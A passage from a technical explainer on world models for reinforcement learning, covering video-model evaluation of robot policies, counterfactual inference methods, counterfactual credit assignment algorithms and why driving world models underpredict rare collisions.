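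The models also misrepresented how policies fail. In one task, arranging blocks by size, 66% of a policy's runs in the simulator failed while grasping the small block. In one video model, 6% of runs failed at that point, and most failures happened later, when the robot put a block down. An engineer who relied on those videos would try to improve how the policy places blocks instead of how it grasps them.

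The models' predictions were similarly poor when a scene changed slightly. In the simulator, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 pairs of similar scenes, chosen because the policy did much better in one than in the other, 95% of the predictions understated the difference. The Veo study got better results with changed scenes, but it compared broad categories of change, which are probably easier to rank than two positions of the same bottle.

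### The price of a real trial

Trials on real robots also have a drawback, which is that they take a lot of human time. Ma, Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenVLA that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials, or 2.4 minutes each. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, each needs about 200 trials for the gap to equal two standard errors. Those 400 trials would take about 16 hours, and developers may want to compare dozens of versions.

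dWorldEval needs 30 to 90 seconds per episode on one graphics processor. That is only about two to five times faster, but a company can run many processors at once, and nobody has to put the banana back on the table. Generated tests also can't break anything. What they can't do is remove the model's own bias, however many episodes they include.

A few real trials can correct some of that bias, just as the doubly robust estimator corrects a model's prediction. Suppose a video model predicts 70% success over 1,000 starting scenes, and the developers run 50 of those scenes, picked at random, on the robot. If the model predicted 68% success for those 50 and the robot succeeded in 48%, the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 50%. This estimate is better than one from the 50 real trials alone only if the model predicts fairly well which scenes the robot will fail in. Developers also have to measure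 the correction separately for each policy, since WorldGym's errors had opposite signs for familiar and unfamiliar ones.

Generated tests already look worthwhile for choosing which of many policy versions to try on a robot, provided that the versions resemble those used to check the world model. The evidence is much weaker for using these tests to decide whether a policy is reliable enough to use, or to choose between two good policies.

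### Training inside the same model

A video model that ranks existing policies well may still be unreliable for training new ones. The correlations come from policies that developers built without reference to the model's mistakes. Training inside the model changes a policy to raise its score there, so the policy can learn to exploit those mistakes, as planners do. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that even a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits an error in the model.

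For example, a model that turns some missed grasps into pickups may still rank policies correctly, as long as every policy tested tries to grip properly. But training a policy in that model gives it no incentive to learn a careful grip, and the original correlation would not reveal this.

Training in generated video can still work, but it needs its own test. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that covers two simulators and a real two-armed robot, adapts a world model and a reward model to recordings from a simulator, freezes both, trains a policy on the generated rollouts, and then measures the policy in the original simulator. It evaluates transfer to a physical robot separately. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies inside WorldGym and tests them on real robot arms. Success on the arms supports the policy from that training run. If the developers train for longer, the policy may exploit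 errors in the world model that the earlier one didn't, so they need to test it on the robot again.

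## Can a model say what would have happened in one particular event?

Averages over many events are usually enough to choose between policies, but they aren't enough to explain one event, such as when a family wants to know whether a patient who died would have lived with another treatment. A world model learned from records doesn't have the exact rule F used to answer the question about the boat, and it can't learn that rule from any amount of ordinary data.

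### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose action a leads to an outcome U that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The proof compares two worlds:

1. In world A, the alternative action a' would have led to the same outcome, U. In world B, it would have led to 1 − U.
2. If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so is 1 − U. Each action therefore produces the same even spread of outcomes in both worlds.
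3. A record contains one action and its outcome, never the outcome of the other action in the same event. The two worlds therefore produce the same kind of records, even if an experimenter picks the actions by coin toss.
4. Now take one event in which a led to 0.9. The alternative would have led to 0.9 in world A and to 0.1 in world B.

No algorithm can tell from the records which answer is right. *Counterfactual World Models*, which uses this example, also proves that better training or a larger model can't help. In the worst case, someone who doesn't know which world they are in can do no better than guess 0.5 every time, which they could have done without seeing the outcome.

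A generative model turns random noise into outcomes, so an engineer could work out which noise would have produced the observed outcome and reuse it with the other action. But the reused noise need not stand for the same current, gust or illness, because training only requires the right spread of outcomes for each action. A model that turns noise n into the outcome n under a could turn it into either n or 1 − n under a', and both versions fit the records equally well.

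Every individual counterfactual thus depends on something besides the records, either a known mechanism or an assumption about one.

### Infer, change, predict

The boat example used the standard method, *structural counterfactual inference*, which is to infer the disturbance, replace the action and predict again. The method needs a *structural causal model*, a set of rules like F in which all the randomness comes from hidden factors.

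Often several disturbances could explain the same observation, so the first step gives each one a probability. Suppose fog hid this morning's landing point, and drifts of 40 and 60 metres are equally likely. The upstream heading moves the landing point 30 metres upstream, so on that heading the boat would have landed 10 or 30 metres below the dock, with equal probability.

In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) tried the method on a version of Sokoban with three boxes on a 10×10 grid. At every step, each tile had a 90% chance of looking empty to the player, so the hidden factor was the puzzle's layout. The researchers supplied the true rules of movement, and the model had to learn only which layouts occur. When the model generated layouts from scratch, many were impossible to solve, and policies tested on them got very inaccurate scores. When it inferred each layout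 from a full 50-step recording of random play, the scores were accurate. Shorter recordings gave larger errors, and importance sampling on the same recordings was off by more than 80%.

If the model is right, the average of its individual counterfactuals over all recorded events equals the interventional answer, so they can produce accurate policy scores. For instance, the boat's two possible landing points on the upstream heading average to 10 metres above the dock. But a correct average doesn't show that the individual answers are right, since worlds A and B have the same averages.

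Sokoban avoids this ambiguity because its rules leave nothing to chance once the layout is known. Buesing and colleagues also trained the inference step using the true layouts, which ordinary records wouldn't include. They warn that if the inference is poor, a bad outcome caused by the circumstances could appear to result from the agent's actions, which would make the alternatives look too good.

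### The Gumbel-max method

A model of patients usually gives a probability for each possible next state, and nobody knows the rule behind those probabilities. Oberst and Sontag illustrate the difficulty with four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under a | Probability under a' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

One way to build a rule is to draw e at random between 0 and 1 and give each outcome a stretch of that range as long as its probability. Placing the stretches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives one rule, and the order 1, 2, 4, 3 gives another. Both reproduce the table exactly. If action a led to outcome 2, then e lies between 0.25 and 0.5 under either rule. Under a', that part of the range belongs to outcome 3 in the first rule and outcome 4 in the second.

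The first answer seems odd. Switching to a' makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, yet outcome 2 would have become outcome 3. Oberst and Sontag exclude such cases by assuming *counterfactual stability*. Under this assumption, an observed outcome i could have become outcome j only if

p'_j / p_j > p'_i / p_i

where p and p' are the probabilities under the two actions. The ratio is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. Outcome 2 could therefore have stayed the same or become outcome 4, but stability alone doesn't determine how likely each was. In this example, it allows any split from 0% to 100%.

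The *Gumbel-max* method picks one split by assuming a specific rule:

outcome = the j with the largest log p_j + g_j

Each g_j is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, which makes outcome j win with probability p_j. To answer a counterfactual, the method draws many sets of g for which the observed outcome wins. It keeps each set fixed, replaces p with p', and finds the new winner. In the example, the outcome remains 2 with probability 77% and becomes 4 with probability 23%.

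Stability is an assumption that no data can confirm, and it is very strong when there are only two outcomes. In the hospital where 40% of severe patients died with the drug and 50% without it, stability implies that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The drug must then save 10 of every 100 severe patients, so someone who died untreated would have had a 20% chance of surviving with it. But the same death rates also fit a drug that saves 50 of every 100 severe patients and kills 40 others, in which case everyone who died untreated would have survived with it. Assuming stability therefore rules out in advance a harm that a doctor may be worried about, such as a fatal allergic reaction to the drug.

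Oberst and Sontag don't present the method as a reliable way to score policies. In their sepsis simulation, they hid glucose levels and diabetes status from the learned model, then found the policy that did best in that model. This policy was worse than the one that had produced the records, but it scored higher under weighted importance sampling, model rollouts and the counterfactuals.

The counterfactuals did help show why. In 10% of the 1,000 recorded episodes, the patient died but the model predicted that the new policy would probably have led to discharge. For one such patient, the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick recovery because glucose wasn't among its inputs. A doctor could spot this error by comparing the prediction with the patient's chart.

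### Adding back the surprise

*Counterfactual World Models*, from November 2026, proposes a simpler method for physical systems, called *residual reuse*:

counterfactual = observed outcome + prediction for a' − prediction for a

Suppose a model predicts that the boat will land 10 metres downstream, but it lands 13 metres downstream. For another heading, the model predicts 6 metres. If we assume that the boat would also have drifted 3 metres further than predicted on that heading, it would have landed 6 + (13 − 10) = 9 metres downstream. This method works with an ordinary world model without retraining it, and any error that affects both predictions equally cancels out.

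The answer is exact if the disturbance adds the same amount under every action, and no other rule is exact in all such cases. In the U example, both predictions are 0.5, so the rule always returns the observed outcome. This is always correct in world A, but in world B the rule's average squared error is four times that of always guessing 0.5.

According to the paper, many physical systems are close to the favourable case over short periods. The boat's engine and the current push it separately. In a short step of length h, each moves the boat by an amount roughly proportional to h. The heading changes the effect of the current only by taking the boat somewhere the current is different, and this change is proportional to h². Halving the step therefore cuts the error to about a quarter but only halves the drift. The paper also contains a proof that no method can guarantee a faster improvement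 from the same information.

The rule fails when the disturbance scales the action instead of adding to it. Suppose a worn actuator delivers 80% of its command on average, but on one occasion it delivers half. For a command of 10, the model predicted 8 and the actuator delivered 5. For a command of 20, the model predicts 16, so the rule gives 5 + 16 − 8 = 13. The true result would have been 10, so the rule is closer than the model alone. But for a command of −10, the rule gives −11 and the model alone gives −8, while the true result would have been −5, so the rule increases the error. Multiplying the model's prediction by 5/8 would be right in both cases, but choosing that correction requires knowing how the actuator was failing.

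Records can sometimes reveal a fault like this, because a scaling fault makes outcomes vary more under larger commands. But they can't show that no such fault exists. In world B, outcomes vary equally under both actions, and the rule still fails badly.

### What the simulated tests found

The researchers tested residual reuse in simulators, which can supply the true counterfactual outcomes. They compared predictions by R², the share of the variation in those outcomes that a method explains. They also had a planner search for a command that would have reached a given goal in the event that had just happened, using a goal that at least one command would have reached.

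| Method | R² | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| World model alone | 38–46% | 9–25% |
| True simulator, outcome not seen | 49–51% | 14–23% |
| World model with residual reuse | 86–96% | 35–69% |

The R² figures cover four tasks, including moving a robot hand and carrying a glass of liquid. The planning figures also include an underwater vehicle task, where R² was only 71–74% with the standard amount of training data and reached 90–94% with 16 times as much.

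The researchers adjusted the disturbances to account for about half the variation, so even a perfect simulator couldn't do much better than 50% without information about the outcome. The comparison measures how much the outcome reveals about the event, and it doesn't mean the world model would plan better beforehand. When the planner with the true simulator was also given the disturbance, it reached every goal.

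The predicted failures also occurred. When a fault scaled the robot hand's commands, R² for the correction that had worked best fell to about −12%, while the world model alone scored 41–42%. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. When a pusher might hit or miss a block, the correction did worse than ignoring the outcome, even when the researchers supplied the exact average predictions.

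The rule must also operate on suitable quantities, such as positions. When applied directly to the pixels of the boat images, it left a dark imprint and a blurred second boat.

A current that varies from place to place causes less error as long as it varies gradually. When the eddies were five boat lengths across, the variation increased the rule's squared error by about 8% of the squared error that remains when the outcome is ignored. When they were 1.25 boat lengths across, the increase was 49%. How fast the eddies changed made almost no difference, because the boat would meet the current at the same moment on either heading.

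### Bounds instead of one assumed answer

When nobody knows the mechanism, it's possible to calculate the range of answers that all the compatible mechanisms would give. Let p be the probability of what actually happened, under the action taken. Let q be the probability of the outcome in question, under the alternative. Without any assumption about the mechanism, the counterfactual probability lies between

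max(0, (p + q − 1) / p) and min(1, q / p)

For a severe patient who died untreated, p is 0.5 and q, the chance of surviving with the drug, is 0.6, so the probability that the drug would have saved this patient is between 20% and 100%. In the four-outcome example, the bounds for outcomes 2, 3 and 4 are all 0% to 100%.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) narrows the range with two assumptions, stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Counterfactual monotonicity means that the observed outcome can't be less likely in the counterfactual than it normally is under the alternative action, and that an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't be more likely. The paper's formulas then put outcome 2 between 50% and 100% and outcome 4 between 0% and 50%. The Gumbel-max answers, 77% and 23%, are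 inside these ranges. The narrower bounds hold only if the assumptions do, so they reduce the dependence on an untestable choice but don't remove it.

Lally and colleagues also allow for the fact that p and q are estimates. They calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability and take the most extreme answers that those intervals allow. In one gridworld, they used the records of a poor policy to bound what a better policy, whose true average return is 333, would have earned in the same events. The table gives average bounds over 100 recorded paths:

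| Data used to learn the model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 |
| True probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

More data brings the bounds closer to those in the last row but can't make them narrower than those. The remaining gap of 138 comes entirely from not knowing the mechanism.

After a failure, we can also use the bounds to find the fewest actions that would have had to change to guarantee a good enough expected return. On one gridworld path that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it.

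The Gumbel-max method often gave too few changes. On Frozen Lake, a simple navigation task, plans based on it had an average worst-case return of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for plans based on the bounds. The bounds should win this test, because Lally and colleagues designed the plans based on them for the worst case. Relying on one assumed mechanism can therefore lead to poor plans if the mechanism is wrong, but this result doesn't establish how often it is wrong.

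### Decisions that need an individual answer

For a planner choosing an action in advance, worlds A and B are interchangeable. In either world, both actions have an average outcome of 0.5 and a 20% chance of an outcome above 0.8. Even a cautious planner that cares more about bad outcomes than good ones would gain nothing from knowing which world it was in. The worlds differ only in how the two actions' outcomes pair up within an event. Switching from a to a' never makes the outcome worse in world A, but in world B it does half the time.

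Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, consider losses that depend on what would have happened under the options not chosen. They show that records with coverage and no confounding determine a policy's expected loss if and only if the loss is *additive*, meaning a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of just one option. With only two options, every additive loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss that ignores the unchosen option's outcome.

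"Do no harm" is not additive. Suppose each death counts as a loss of 1, and a death caused by the drug counts as an extra 1. Without the drug, 100 severe patients have an expected loss of 50. With it, 40 die, and the drug may have caused none, some or all of those deaths, so the loss is between 40 and 80. Since that range includes 50, we can't tell from the hospital's records whether to give the drug. If the extra loss were only 0.2 per death, the total would be at most 48, and the bounds would be enough to justify giving it.

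Some concerns that sound counterfactual depend only on averages. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. The judge may regret detaining people who would have committed no crime if released. The expected regret depends only on how many people would commit no crime if released, which records can show under the same conditions. A judge may also want to avoid releasing people who go on to commit a crime that supervision would have prevented. That depends on what the same person would do if released with supervision and without it, and only one of those outcomes can happen.

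Questions about a past event usually need an answer specific to that event. Oberst and Sontag note that establishing medical malpractice requires showing that the injury would not have happened without the lapse in care. Similarly, engineers may want to know whether a robot failed because of its command or a gust of wind.

An individual answer can also improve later decisions, but only if the same disturbance is still present. *Counterfactual World Models* let a planner retry the same event twice, and its success rose to 51–97%. The paper then tested the planner on three moves in a row, reusing the error from each move to plan the next. When a fault lasted the whole episode, reusing the error raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When the disturbance changed at every step, the effect ranged from −4 to +6 percentage points. When there was no disturbance, success fell by 4 to 15 points because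 the planner was correcting for a fault that didn't exist.

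## How do counterfactuals separate the effect of an action from luck?

A planner that reuses its estimate of the last event's disturbance may choose a worse action if that estimate is wrong. Learning algorithms can use the same kind of estimate with less risk, because they record the return the agent actually receives and use the counterfactual only for comparison. Under one condition, errors in the counterfactual slow learning but don't bias it.

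### Subtracting a baseline

*Policy gradient* methods adjust a policy's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. For a single decision, the simplest of them, REINFORCE, estimates the best direction of change as

gradient = average of (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

G is the return after the action. ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that raises the probability of action a. The *baseline*, b, is a number to compare the return with. The update makes the action more likely if G is above b and less likely if G is below it. For a whole episode, the algorithm adds up these updates over all the steps.

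If b doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average unchanged. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so the changes average to zero:

Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = 0, summed over actions a

This holds for any b, including a very inaccurate one.

Suppose the return is the action (0 or 1, equally likely) plus a luck term of −10 or +10. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing action 1, so ∇ log π is +0.5 for action 1 and −0.5 for action 0. The true gradient is 0.25. The table shows the gradient estimate from each kind of episode.

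| Baseline | Action 1, good luck | Action 1, bad luck | Action 0, good luck | Action 0, bad luck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the average return) | 5.25 | −4.75 | −4.75 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Luck + 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Luck + 3.5 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| The whole return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant baseline leaves noise of 10 around an effect of 1, so the agent needs about 1,600 episodes before the gradient equals two standard errors. When the baseline includes the luck, G − b is +0.5 or −0.5, and a single episode gives the exact gradient. The third baseline is too high by 3, which adds back some noise but doesn't change the average gradient.

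The last baseline predicts the return perfectly, including the action's own contribution, so subtracting it leaves nothing to learn from. A baseline that contains part of that contribution removes part of the effect. One that counts the action twice (luck + 2a) reverses the sign of the gradient, making it −0.25.

A baseline can include luck that was only revealed after the action, but not anything the action caused. Suppose a drug saves patients by lowering their blood pressure. If the baseline includes each patient's blood pressure from the day after treatment, it already accounts for the improvement, and the drug gets no credit. Blood pressure measured before treatment is safe to include.

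### Learning what counts as luck

*Counterfactual credit assignment* (CCA) learns which hindsight is safe. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives the estimator as

gradient = average of (G − V(s, Φ)) × ∇ log π(a | s), where Φ is independent of a given s

Φ summarizes the episode, including what happened after the action, and V is the average return given the state and that summary. In Alice's football game, Φ might describe how strong her teammate turned out to be. If the independence condition holds, the estimator is unbiased, and the average squared difference between the return and the baseline is no larger than with an ordinary value function.

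One network learns to produce a Φ that helps predict the return. A second network learns to predict the action from Φ and the state. Training penalises the first network whenever Φ improves the second network's prediction.

In a simple test from 2020, the agent saw a number and had to choose the same number, with random noise added to its reward. More noise badly hurt the ordinary policy gradient but barely affected CCA. But with very little noise, CCA got worse, because Φ still contained some information about the action and the algorithm attributed part of the agent's success to chance. Weakening the independence penalty made this much worse. The paper compares the extreme case, where the agent treats every outcome as chance, to "learned helplessness".

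The main experiment used a game called Key-to-Door. The agent can pick up a key, which gives no immediate reward, and then collects ten apples in a second room. At the end, it earns 1 for opening a door if it has the key. In the difficult version, the apples in an episode are worth either 1 or 10 each, so luck can change the return by 90 while the key changes it by 1. A standard method needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while CCA solved the task quickly and consistently. When apples were always worth 1, both methods solved it.

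### Working backwards from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how likely each earlier action was, given what followed. Their method (HCA) estimates the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of Σ γ^k × [h(a | s, s_k) / π(a | s)] × R_k, summed over later steps k

Here h is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it reached state s_k after k steps, and R_k is the reward in that state. A ratio of 1 means the action did not change the probability of reaching s_k.

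Suppose a boat picks between two headings with equal probability, half its crossings reach the dock, and 80% of those began with heading 1. Dividing each heading's share of the successful crossings by the probability of picking it gives ratios of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for heading 1 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for heading 2. Multiplying these by the average reward of 0.5 gives values of 0.8 and 0.2, ignoring discounting. Each successful crossing helps estimate the value of both headings, including the one the boat didn't take.

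A second version conditions on the return instead of on later states, and replaces G − b with

(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G)) × G

This is unbiased only if every action could have produced every return that occurs. The luck example breaks this condition because each of its four possible returns (11, −9, 10 and −10) can come from only one action. The average gradient is then 0.125, half the true value. If the luck were normally distributed, either action could produce any return, so the condition would hold.

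In the main test of noise, an agent's first choice determined whether it ended with a reward or a penalty. In between, it passed through states that looked the same after either choice and gave random rewards. The state-based version performed best as the noise grew, because a ratio of 1 removes those random rewards from the comparison. The return-based version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient. In another task, which hid the state that the action had led to, only the return-based version of the two helped.

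States can also reveal too much. Suppose a boat can reach the same dock from the east or the west for the same reward, and its final state includes the direction it faces. That direction reveals the choice, so the ratio is 2 for the approach it took and 0 for the other. All the credit goes to whatever the boat happened to do, as in REINFORCE. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, avoid this with a method called COCOA, which conditions on the reward or on a learned description of it:

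contribution = h(a | s, reward) / π(a | s) − 1

In the dock example, this is zero for both approaches. Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on tasks small enough to compute the true gradient, including a simplified Key-to-Door. They found that COCOA had lower bias and variance than HCA and common alternatives. Its variance can still be high when immediate rewards are noisy.

Despite its name, COCOA doesn't hold the luck of one event fixed. Like HCA, it learns its probabilities from many episodes.

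### One agent in a team

For one member of a team, the other members' actions are a kind of luck. An older method, the difference reward, compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action. This usually requires a simulator, and someone has to choose the default. In *COMA*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the default with an average over the agent's own policy:

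A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_others) − Σ π_i(a') Q(s, a', a_others), summed over agent i's possible actions a'

Q is a *critic*, a network that estimates the team's return from everyone's actions. Suppose two robots get a return of 1 if both lift a table and 0 otherwise, and each lifts half the time. If robot 1 lifts and robot 2 doesn't, robot 1's action made no difference, so its credit is 0 − 0 = 0. If both lift, robot 1's credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

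Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit could see only a small area. On average, COMA clearly outperformed other methods of the same type, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see the whole battlefield.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) measures an agent's contribution by removing that agent. In a team of a "Thinker" and a "Solver", it credits the Thinker with the joint reward minus the reward the Solver gets alone. The Solver's solo attempt doesn't use the Thinker's current output, so that output doesn't affect the baseline.

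Li and colleagues proposed a credit assignment method that changes some actions in a recorded episode and reuses the recorded results wherever the state and action still match. They compared it with older methods on a 100-step task where the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss decides it. Without added noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, all the older methods got worse and the new one did best. On this task, the new method doubled the number of simulated steps per episode.

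### Baselines from a counterfactual world model

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, used a world model to generate the baseline. Their model takes an observed transition as an extra input and predicts what another action would have led to with the same luck. The algorithm, RLB, works as follows:

1. Let the agent play a real episode.
2. From a state in that episode, generate three alternative continuations. The policy draws new actions, and the model reuses the luck from each step of the real episode.
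3. For each of the four continuations, use the average return of the other three as the baseline.
4. Update the policy using all four.

They compared it mainly with RLOO, which does the same but gives every continuation its own luck.

We can't tell from the records which individual counterfactuals are true. However, Kim and colleagues prove that RLB is unbiased when it uses the exact counterfactuals of any mechanism that reproduces the environment's probabilities, so choosing the wrong one of worlds A and B would affect only the variance. Kim and colleagues also tested this in a small river-swimming task with several mechanisms that had the same probabilities, and all gave almost the same average gradient. RLB's variance was about the same as RLOO's for a random policy and about half of RLOO's for a nearly optimal one.

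The first test of learning used a version of the number-matching task in which random noise shifts the agent's choice before the reward is calculated. The table gives the variance of the gradient for a random policy and the size of the bias relative to the true gradient.

| Method | Variance, almost no noise | Variance, high noise | Relative bias, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 95.8 | 301,493 | none |
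| CCA | 36.8 | 121,238 | 8.70 |
| RLOO, true simulator | 70.6 | 268,276 | none |
| RLOO, learned world model | 70.5 | 265,281 | 1.79 |
| RLB, true counterfactuals | 70.6 | 5,989 | none |
| RLB, learned model | 70.6 | 5,987 | 0.003 |

Using the same noise for the observed and counterfactual outcomes cut the variance about 45-fold compared with RLOO when noise was high, and made no difference when there was almost no noise. The counterfactual model was also easier to learn, because it could take the noise from the observed outcome and only had to predict the effect of the changed choice. However, it was trained on pairs of outcomes with the same noise, and generating such pairs normally requires a simulator.

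RLB also beat a version of COMA that used the simulator instead of a learned critic, in tests with 8, 20 or 60 agents whose rewards depended on everyone's choices. Every simulated alternative counted as an interaction in that comparison, which added 20 interactions per agent to each COMA episode.

For the dinosaur game built into the Chrome browser, the researchers used only recorded play. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images, to predict the next frame. They then ran it backwards on a real frame to recover the noise behind it, and forwards again with a different action. The agent has to jump over, duck under or ignore obstacles, and the researchers changed the game so that jumping wasn't nearly always the best choice. Averages over 15 training runs were:

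| Method | Obstacles hit |
|---|---|
| RLOO, real game | 7.3% |
| RLOO, learned world model | 7.9% |
| RLB, real game | 3.3% |
| RLB, learned model | 3.8% |
| PPO, a standard method, real game | 3.3% |

The RLOO results had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between runs, so a few bad runs may explain much of the gap. PPO did as well as RLB without using any counterfactuals. Training with the learned model needed less real play but took longer, with 100 updates taking 75 minutes compared with about seven in the game itself.

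The researchers also checked whether the baseline contained information about the real action. A classifier could identify that action from the recovered noise 98% of the time. From the generated counterfactual frame, it succeeded only 53.4% of the time, no better than the 54.8% it reached from the preceding frame and the new action alone. As far as this classifier could detect, the information about the real action in the noise did not carry over to the frames that determine the predicted returns.

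### When shared luck helps a comparison

Yang and colleagues give a formula for the benefit of sharing luck when comparing two plans. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the plans' returns and ρ the correlation between them when both plans face the same circumstances. With M pairs of rollouts, the variance of the estimated difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / M

With separate circumstances, the last term in the brackets is zero. If the standard deviations are equal, sharing circumstances therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. Suppose one plan's average return is higher by 1, each return has a standard deviation of 10, and ρ is 0.99. The difference then equals two standard errors after 800 pairs of rollouts with separate circumstances, but after only eight pairs with shared ones.

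A negative correlation between the actions' outcomes raises the variance instead. Kim and colleagues constructed a task in which chance decides which of two actions is better, so whatever helps one hurts the other. In this task, RLB had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO. As they added luck that affected both actions equally, the ratio fell to 1 and then to 0.35.

Testing both plans in the same circumstances also cancels errors that affect them equally. Suppose a model overstates every return by 5 on days with a current. A plan tested on more of those days than the other gains an unfair advantage. Testing both on the same days removes the error from every comparison, whereas with separate days it averages out only over enough of them. An error that affects just one plan remains either way. The ranking is still correct if the true difference between the plans is larger than the average difference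 between these plan-specific errors.

These results are mathematical. *WhatIf* also describes experiments, but reports no results from them, in which a simulator would restore a state and try another action with the same random numbers. They would measure how many rollouts it takes to get a correct ranking and how often changing plans does harm. Yang and colleagues expect the correlation to be close to 1 for similar robot movements. That seems plausible for movements through free space, but less so when a small change can determine whether the gripper touches an object.

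### Why planning tolerates less error

In the luck example, a baseline that was too high by 3 left the average gradient at 0.25. If a planner's model overrated action 0 by 3, the planner would always choose action 0 and lose 1 each time, however many rollouts it ran. The baseline is safer because the evidence about the action comes from a real return.

A very inaccurate baseline can still make learning impractical. If the baseline were wrong by 100, the agent would need about 160,000 episodes for the gradient to equal two standard errors.

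Bias arises if the baseline depends on the action, as in the blood pressure example, or if an algorithm treats a predicted return as one the agent actually received. COMA treats its critic's predictions this way, so if the critic overestimates an action's return, the policy is pushed towards that action. RLB does the same in step 4, when it updates the policy on the three generated continuations as well as the real one. Kim and colleagues prove that RLB's bias at each step is at most the average error in the predicted returns multiplied by the largest possible size of ∇ log π.

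This bias can be large while the model is still learning. In the number-matching task with moderate noise, it was as large as the gradient before training, 1.43 times as large partway through, and 0.0025 times as large at the end. An engineer could avoid this source of bias by using the generated continuations only as baselines for the real episode, but the policy would then learn from one continuation in each group instead of four. The baseline would also still have to be independent of the real action.

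## When do wrong answers lead to unsafe plans?

A wrong prediction is most dangerous when it misses a rare and very harmful event. Measures of average performance can easily hide this kind of error.

Suppose a car's records contain 10,000 driving decisions. In 200 of them the car cut in ahead of another vehicle, and 0.5% of those cut-ins, or one, ended in a collision. A world model that never predicts a collision is right about the other 9,999 decisions, or 99.99%. Now suppose a cut-in gains 1 by saving time and a collision costs 1,000. The true value of a cut-in is

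1 − 0.005 × 1,000 = −4

The model leaves out the second term and predicts +1. A planner that relies on this prediction cuts in at every chance, and each cut-in has a selection regret of 4 compared with staying in lane.

This planner forgoes a gain of 1 with a false alarm and loses 999 with a missed collision. Cutting in is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 1,000. It would take about 3,000 cut-ins without a collision to be 95% confident of that. If the true risk is 0.5%, there is a 37% chance that 200 recorded cut-ins include no collision.

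Even with a perfect model, a planner can miss a danger if it runs too few rollouts. If 0.5% of rollouts end in a collision, a batch of ten has a 95% chance of containing none.

### What careful drivers leave out of the records

Drivers also try to avoid collisions. They cut in when there is room and brake when something goes wrong, so even the risky situations in their records nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests what video models learn from such records. For each of 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents, each model received one frame from shortly before the impact and the path the car actually followed, and had to predict what other road users would do.

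With half a second left before impact, the models Vista and GEM generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes, respectively. Often the generated car left the path it had been given and stopped in time. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed, or an approaching van vanished. Similarly, in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that when they changed the car's action in a recorded episode, the new video could leave out the car that had pulled out in front of it.

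The survivorship researchers trained their own model on routine driving and real accident videos. It generated collisions in 86% of the accident scenes. It also generated collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful clips, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. The accident scenes came from the same collection as its training videos, which may have helped it.

These rates can be applied to the 200 cut-ins, if the car cuts in only when the model predicts no collision:

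| Rule | Cut-ins made | Expected collisions | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut in | 200 | 1 | −800 |
| Use a model with Vista's rates | 196 | 0.91 | −714 |
| Use a model with the accident-trained model's rates | 183 | 0.14 | +43 |
| Never cut in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accident-trained model would make about 16 errors on these cut-ins, while a model that never predicts a collision makes one. Yet the accident-trained model leads to much better decisions. The table is only an illustration, because a planner has to choose long before the last half-second.

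### Adding crashes to the training data

Nobody can stage thousands of real crashes to train a model, so *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) used a driving simulator. It collected 88,000 short clips there, some from a competent driver and others from one that picked its steering and speed at random, and added them to millions of clips of human driving.

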